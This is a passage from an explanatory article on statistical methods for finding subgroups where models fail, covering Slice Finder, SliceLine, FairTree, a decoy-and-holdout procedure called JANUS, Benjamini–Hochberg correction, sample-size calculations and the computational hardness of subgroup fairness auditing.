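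Kelly and colleagues estimated consistency from six answers to every question. If *c* of the six are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C counts the ways of choosing four. With five correct answers out of six, the chance is 5/15, or one-third. One mistake therefore lowers the score a lot, and a small gap between models on single tries can become a wide gap in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

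Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and most were mistakes about position, direction or number. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them include an image and at least one model had got each question wrong while the benchmark was being built. Language models also assigned the causes, and two of them agreed on 84% of cases, but Beesetty's results show why agreement with people would be better evidence.

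Failures within a family were surprisingly scattered. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than chance to fail its variants, and among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had just one troublesome question. "Counting objects" would poorly describe where a particular model fails, because a model that fails one counting question usually gets the others right.

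But different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. This supports Saban's idea of looking at which models fail a task, but it also shows how hard it is to turn the result into a slice. The other three variants test the same skill, and reviewers had checked that the family's logic was consistent and its answers unambiguous, so naming the skill does not explain why that one question was so hard.

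## Telling a real slice from a chance pattern

A search that compares many slices will find some with high error rates by luck alone. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its inputs and its errors fall at random, so no slice is truly worse than another. A slice of 50 examples will contain five errors on average and has about a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more. An error rate of 20% would therefore be a fair warning sign in a slice chosen beforehand. But among 100 separate slices of this size, there is a 92% chance that at least one reaches 20%, and more often than not the worst will have at least 11 errors.

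Testing many slices creates what statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. A significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm on one harmless slice in 20 on average, so eight independent tests of harmless slices have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Slices often overlap, which changes that chance but not the average number of false alarms. A thousand tests of harmless slices still produce 50 on average.

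### Searching combinations of recorded properties

The number of candidate slices grows fastest when a program combines properties that the dataset already records, such as age and occupation. Twenty yes/no properties give 9,920 possible slices defined by one, two or three conditions.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, an early tool for this kind of search. It starts with single conditions and adds one at a time, but does not subdivide a slice it has already flagged. To be flagged, a slice must first have a large enough effect size:

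effect size = √2 × (mean loss in the slice − mean loss outside it) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the loss inside and outside the slice, so an effect size of 1 means the average losses differ by about one standard deviation. The slice must then pass a significance test. On census data, where a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the largest slice Slice Finder returned was married people. This slice contained nearly half of the data and had an effect size of 0.58.

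Slice Finder uses a method called alpha-investing because the number of tests is not known in advance. It starts with a small budget for false alarms, which grows with each significant result. Slice Finder stakes the whole budget on each test instead of saving some for later ones, on the assumption that many of the real problems will turn up early.

The order of the two checks weakens this protection, because Slice Finder uses its budget only on slices that have already passed the effect-size check on the same data. Chung and colleagues required an effect size of at least 0.4 in several experiments. A slice of 25 examples that reaches 0.4 by luck will typically have a *p*-value below 0.03, so the significance test mostly repeats the first check. The budget also doesn't account for the slices that failed the first check. The problem is smaller for large slices, which rarely reach 0.4 by chance.

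Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made the search exact, so that it always finds the highest-scoring combinations. The score rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = *w*(*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − *w*)(*n*/*m* − 1)

The slice has *m* of the *n* examples and an error rate of *e*ₛ, the overall error rate is *e*, and *w* sets how much the error rate counts. The earlier model has 98.02% accuracy and fails on half of a slice that makes up 2% of the data. That slice scores 20.6 with *w* at 0.95, but −12.4 with *w* at 0.5, which the paper lists as the default. No slice can score above 0 at the default setting, because a slice cannot contain more errors than the model makes in total. SliceLine returns only slices that score above 0, so users have to set *w* higher than 0.5.

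SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries "unlikely" because the program returns only a few top slices, sets a minimum size and leaves people to inspect the results. The default minimum is 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. This offers little protection in a small dataset, where the random slices of 50 in the opening example would all qualify. It helps more with 100,000 examples, where every slice must have at least 1,000. If errors fell at random at a rate of 10%, the worst of 10,000 slices of that size would have an error rate of only about 14%.

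Returning only the top slices does not help separate real slices from chance patterns, because a harmless slice can reach the top by luck. Inspecting the slices may not help much either, because every slice comes with a readable description, so a chance pattern looks as coherent as a real one.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adds statistical tests to the search and avoids dividing properties such as age into bands, because badly placed boundaries can hide a slice. One version sorts the examples by age and keeps a running total of how far each prediction error is above or below the mean. If age makes no difference to the errors, the total stays close to zero. A single test of the total's largest deviation from zero covers every possible cut-off age. In simulations that included a comparison with SliceLine, FairTree had a satisfactory false-positive rate. It also distinguishes a model that consistently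 marks down essays by non-native speakers from one that grades them erratically.

### Decoys and a holdout set

JANUS, the procedure that *Measurement Under Selection* introduced in June 2026, checks patterns that somebody has already proposed. It needs a language model's answers, marked right or wrong, and a fixed list of yes/no properties of the questions. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
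2. For each property, compute the model's error rate on discovery questions with the property, minus its error rate on those without it.
3. Create decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy applies to as many questions as the original property, but any link with the errors is due to chance.
4. Use the decoys to set a threshold, and keep the properties whose difference is at least that large in either direction.
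5. Measure the surviving properties again on the holdout set. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction as before and is at least ten percentage points.

To set the threshold, JANUS estimates the false discovery proportion, the share of selected properties that chance alone would explain. Let *L* be the number of real properties and *K* the number of decoys. If *R* real properties and *D* decoys reach a threshold, the estimate is

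(*L*/*K*) × *D*/*R*

Suppose six of ten real properties and ten of 200 decoys reach the threshold. The ten decoys are 5% of all decoys, so chance would account for about 5% of the ten real properties, or half a property. That is about 8% of the six that reached the threshold. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is no more than 10%.

The holdout check is useful because a property that stood out by luck in the first half of the data will probably not stand out in the second. It also avoids the selection effect in the zebra example, since each property covers questions the model got right as well as those it got wrong.

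### An audit of 160 questions

In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Half of the questions took one lookup, in a table that gave the code for each project. The other half took three, because the model had to find the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. It answered 102 of the 160 questions correctly, with an error rate of 7.5% on the one-lookup questions and 65% on the three-lookup questions. In one case it returned the vendor's identifier, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

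JANUS tested five properties and five combinations of them and confirmed six of the ten. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points.

| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Discovery set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar-looking rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
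| Long chain, similar-looking rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The researchers had deliberately made the long chains harder, so this tested whether JANUS could recover a known pattern. Five of the six properties involve long chains and amount to one finding.

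A confirmed combination can still mislead. Long chains in tables written as running text had an error rate of 57.5%, far above that of the other questions. But the percentages imply that the error rate for long chains was even higher in ordinary tables, at 72.5%, so the confirmed pattern is not evidence that running text confuses the model.

The findings also depended on how the questions were divided. Across 200 random splits, JANUS confirmed the long chains every time but confirmed the combination of all three difficulties only 132 times.

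A standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, selected the same six properties. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than

*q* × rank / number of tests

The correction then accepts that property and all those ranked before it. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false findings at or below *q*. With *q* at 0.10, all six properties passed, whereas an uncorrected test at the 5% level accepted only four. The correction can accept more because its limit rises with rank. With ten properties, the limit for the sixth-smallest *p*-value is 0.06.

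### The 93% slice

The researchers then ran the same model on two public benchmarks. JANUS tested seven properties on 150 MuSiQue questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, and 41 properties on 115 LongBench v2 questions about long documents. None of the properties passed even the discovery stage.

SliceLine did return slices on both benchmarks, including one from LongBench v2 where the model was wrong 93% of the time, compared with 51% overall. This slice contained questions about relatively short documents, with many words shared by question and document and few names or similar phrases. JANUS had not tested this combination, so its result does not refute the slice.

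But chance could have produced such a slice. The paper does not give the slice's size. If there were 30 yes/no properties, each dividing the 115 questions in half independently of the others, there would be 32,480 combinations of three conditions, with about 14 questions in each. Even if the model's 59 errors fell at random, about 20 of those combinations would contain 13 or more errors, an error rate of at least 93%.

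Some evidence also counts against one part of the slice. In a separate analysis of 34 LongBench properties, 20 showed a difference of at least ten points on the discovery set. Only one of the 20, the density of names and similar phrases, passed an uncorrected significance test, and none passed after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. With 34 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would typically produce one or two passes. In the discovery set, the model's error rate was 36 points higher on questions with few such phrases, but in the holdout set it was only five points higher.

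### False reports and missed patterns

To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so any pattern was due to chance. They also simulated audits of the same sizes with one real slice. The model was wrong on 40% of the questions outside that slice and more often inside it.

| Audit | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS confirms a true 10-point gap | Gap that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time |
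|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

JANUS reported false patterns more often than Benjamini–Hochberg in all three audits, and six times as often on LongBench v2, even though both used the same holdout check. Before the holdout check, JANUS selected at least one false property in 23% of the LongBench shuffles.

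The small number of decoys explains much of this. When there is no real pattern, each of the 41 properties and 100 decoys is about equally likely to have the largest difference, so one of the properties ranks first about 29% of the time. When that happens, no decoy has as large a difference, so the estimated false discovery proportion is zero and the property passes. Ties probably explain why the observed rate was somewhat lower. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the chance of a false report after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%.

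For a fixed list of yes/no properties, Benjamini–Hochberg seems a better choice than JANUS. The *p*-values can be calculated exactly, so it needs no decoys, and the researchers do not claim that JANUS is superior.

Missed patterns matter more when a search confirms no slices. With samples this small, JANUS would nearly always miss a slice with an error rate ten percentage points higher than the other questions. It confirmed nothing on the public benchmarks, but each could still contain several slices with moderately higher error rates.

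### How many examples a ten-point gap needs

Suppose a slice has *m* members and an error rate of *p*₁, and the other *r* examples have an error rate of *p*₀. The standard error of the observed difference is

*s* = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*m* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*r*)

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of giving a significant result when the true gap between the error rates inside and outside the slice is about 2.8 standard errors. If the slice is a small part of the data, the rest of the data adds little to the standard error, *s*. With error rates of 50% inside the slice and 40% outside, *s* is about 0.5/√*m*, where *m* is the number of examples in the slice. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.8 × 0.5/√*m* gives *m* = 196, about five times the number of subtle fractures in the hip-fracture study. With error rates of 20% and 10%, the slice needs about 125 examples.

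Testing more slices requires stronger evidence for each. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% level by the number of tests.

| Slices tested | Members needed to detect a gap of 50% against 40% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 10 | 330 |
| 41 | 415 |
| 10,000 | 730 |

Searching 10,000 slices instead of testing one requires less than four times as many members in the slice, 730 rather than 200. The slice's rarity has a bigger effect on how large the dataset must be. If the slice makes up 2% of the data, a dataset needs 10,000 examples to include 200 members and 36,500 to include 730.

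An auditor can also search freely in one half of the data and test only the ten most suspicious slices in the other half. The slice then needs 330 members in the second half, or about 660 in total, which is not much better than correcting for all 10,000 slices. Splitting the data is useful mainly because it also works for slices that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as those Domino finds in an embedding.

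These figures do not apply to JANUS, which requires an observed difference of at least ten points in the holdout set. If the true gap is exactly ten points, the observed gap will fall below that minimum about half the time, however large the dataset. An auditor who wants to detect ten-point gaps reliably needs a lower minimum.

### Guarantees for a fixed family of slices

If the auditor fixes the family of slices in advance, they can bound the scores of all the slices at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap. Their program repeatedly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and each time records the largest change in any slice's score after adjusting for the slice's size. The 95th percentile of these changes determines the margin of error for every slice. In large samples, there is a 95%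 chance that all the bounds hold.

The family can even be infinite if it has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways its members can divide up a set of points. Intervals and rectangles qualify, but the family of all possible subsets does not. In one case, a model produced ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. From 4,000 examples, Cherian and Candès could say with 95% confidence that the ranges did so at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1 they considered, and at least 83.0% of the time on every interval of length 2.

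Cherian and Candès use the weaker guarantee of Benjamini–Hochberg to flag slices where a model does badly. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found that the tool wrongly labelled African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The new audit checked combinations of race, sex and age for false-positive rates more than five points above average. It flagged nearly every group of people under 25, and among African-American defendants the problem was concentrated in the young. When there are too many groups to test them all, the paper recommends using half of the data to choose a limited number and the other half to test them.

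Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, point out that the best test depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A regulator who accuses a company needs strong protection against false alarms, while a developer looking for early warnings may care more about missed failures. They provide a separate test for each purpose, and the stricter one gives a lower bound on the gap. If the tolerance is five points, a lower bound of seven establishes a violation. A lower bound of three shows that a gap exists, but not that it exceeds the tolerance.

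Audits that only compare the observed gap with a fixed limit do not distinguish real slices from chance patterns. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises them for ignoring sampling error, especially in small groups defined by several attributes. The thesis proposes tests that adapt to group size.

### Families too large to search

Testing one property at a time can miss a failure completely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. A real dispute of this kind reached the US courts in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) reports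 that the court refused to let five women sue specifically on behalf of black women, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

No imperfect model does equally well on every possible subset, so Kearns and colleagues choose a structured family of groups and limit each group's gap multiplied by its size. A 50-point gap in a group with 2% of the population counts the same as a five-point gap in a group with 20%. An audit can therefore pass a model that fails badly on a very small group.

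For such a family, the main difficulty is finding the worst group without checking them all, rather than getting enough data. With *d* yes/no attributes, there are at least 2ᵈ groups, but the number of examples needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to *d*. Going from 10 attributes to 30 triples the number of examples needed, while the number of groups rises from about a thousand to about a billion.

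Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that problem, one is given labelled examples and a family of simple rules. If any rule in the family predicts the labels somewhat better than a coin toss, the task is to find a rule that also does so. "Agnostic" means that the problem doesn't assume any rule fits the labels perfectly.

The connection is easier to see if we treat the classifier's decisions as the labels. Suppose it approves 50% of people overall, but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. It then approves 42.5% of everyone else. Predicting "approved" for members of the group and "refused" for the rest is right 62% of the time, so an unfairly treated group provides a useful prediction rule. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. The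 same applies to error slices if the labels record whether the model was right or wrong.

Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for the combinations of yes/no attributes that Slice Finder and SliceLine search. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every such auditing problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. SliceLine's exact search can rule out many combinations in ordinary datasets, but in the worst case it may still have to check exponentially many.

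Later research has looked for easier special cases. Hsu and colleagues assume that the attributes follow bell curves and that each group lies on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary must pass through the centre of the data, they can find approximately the worst group in polynomial time. If it can lie anywhere, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, assuming Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard. Even deciding whether a mistreated group exists is hard in this case.

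*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the negative results to boundaries through the centre. The 2024 algorithm can still reach any fixed level of accuracy. But if Learning With Errors is hard, no polynomial-time method can keep the error below a limit that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log *d*) as the number of attributes *d* grows.

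These results all concern the worst case, and real data may be much easier. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for mistreated groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and the search worked well enough to train a fairer classifier. But Hsu and colleagues point out that such shortcuts aren't guaranteed to find the worst group.
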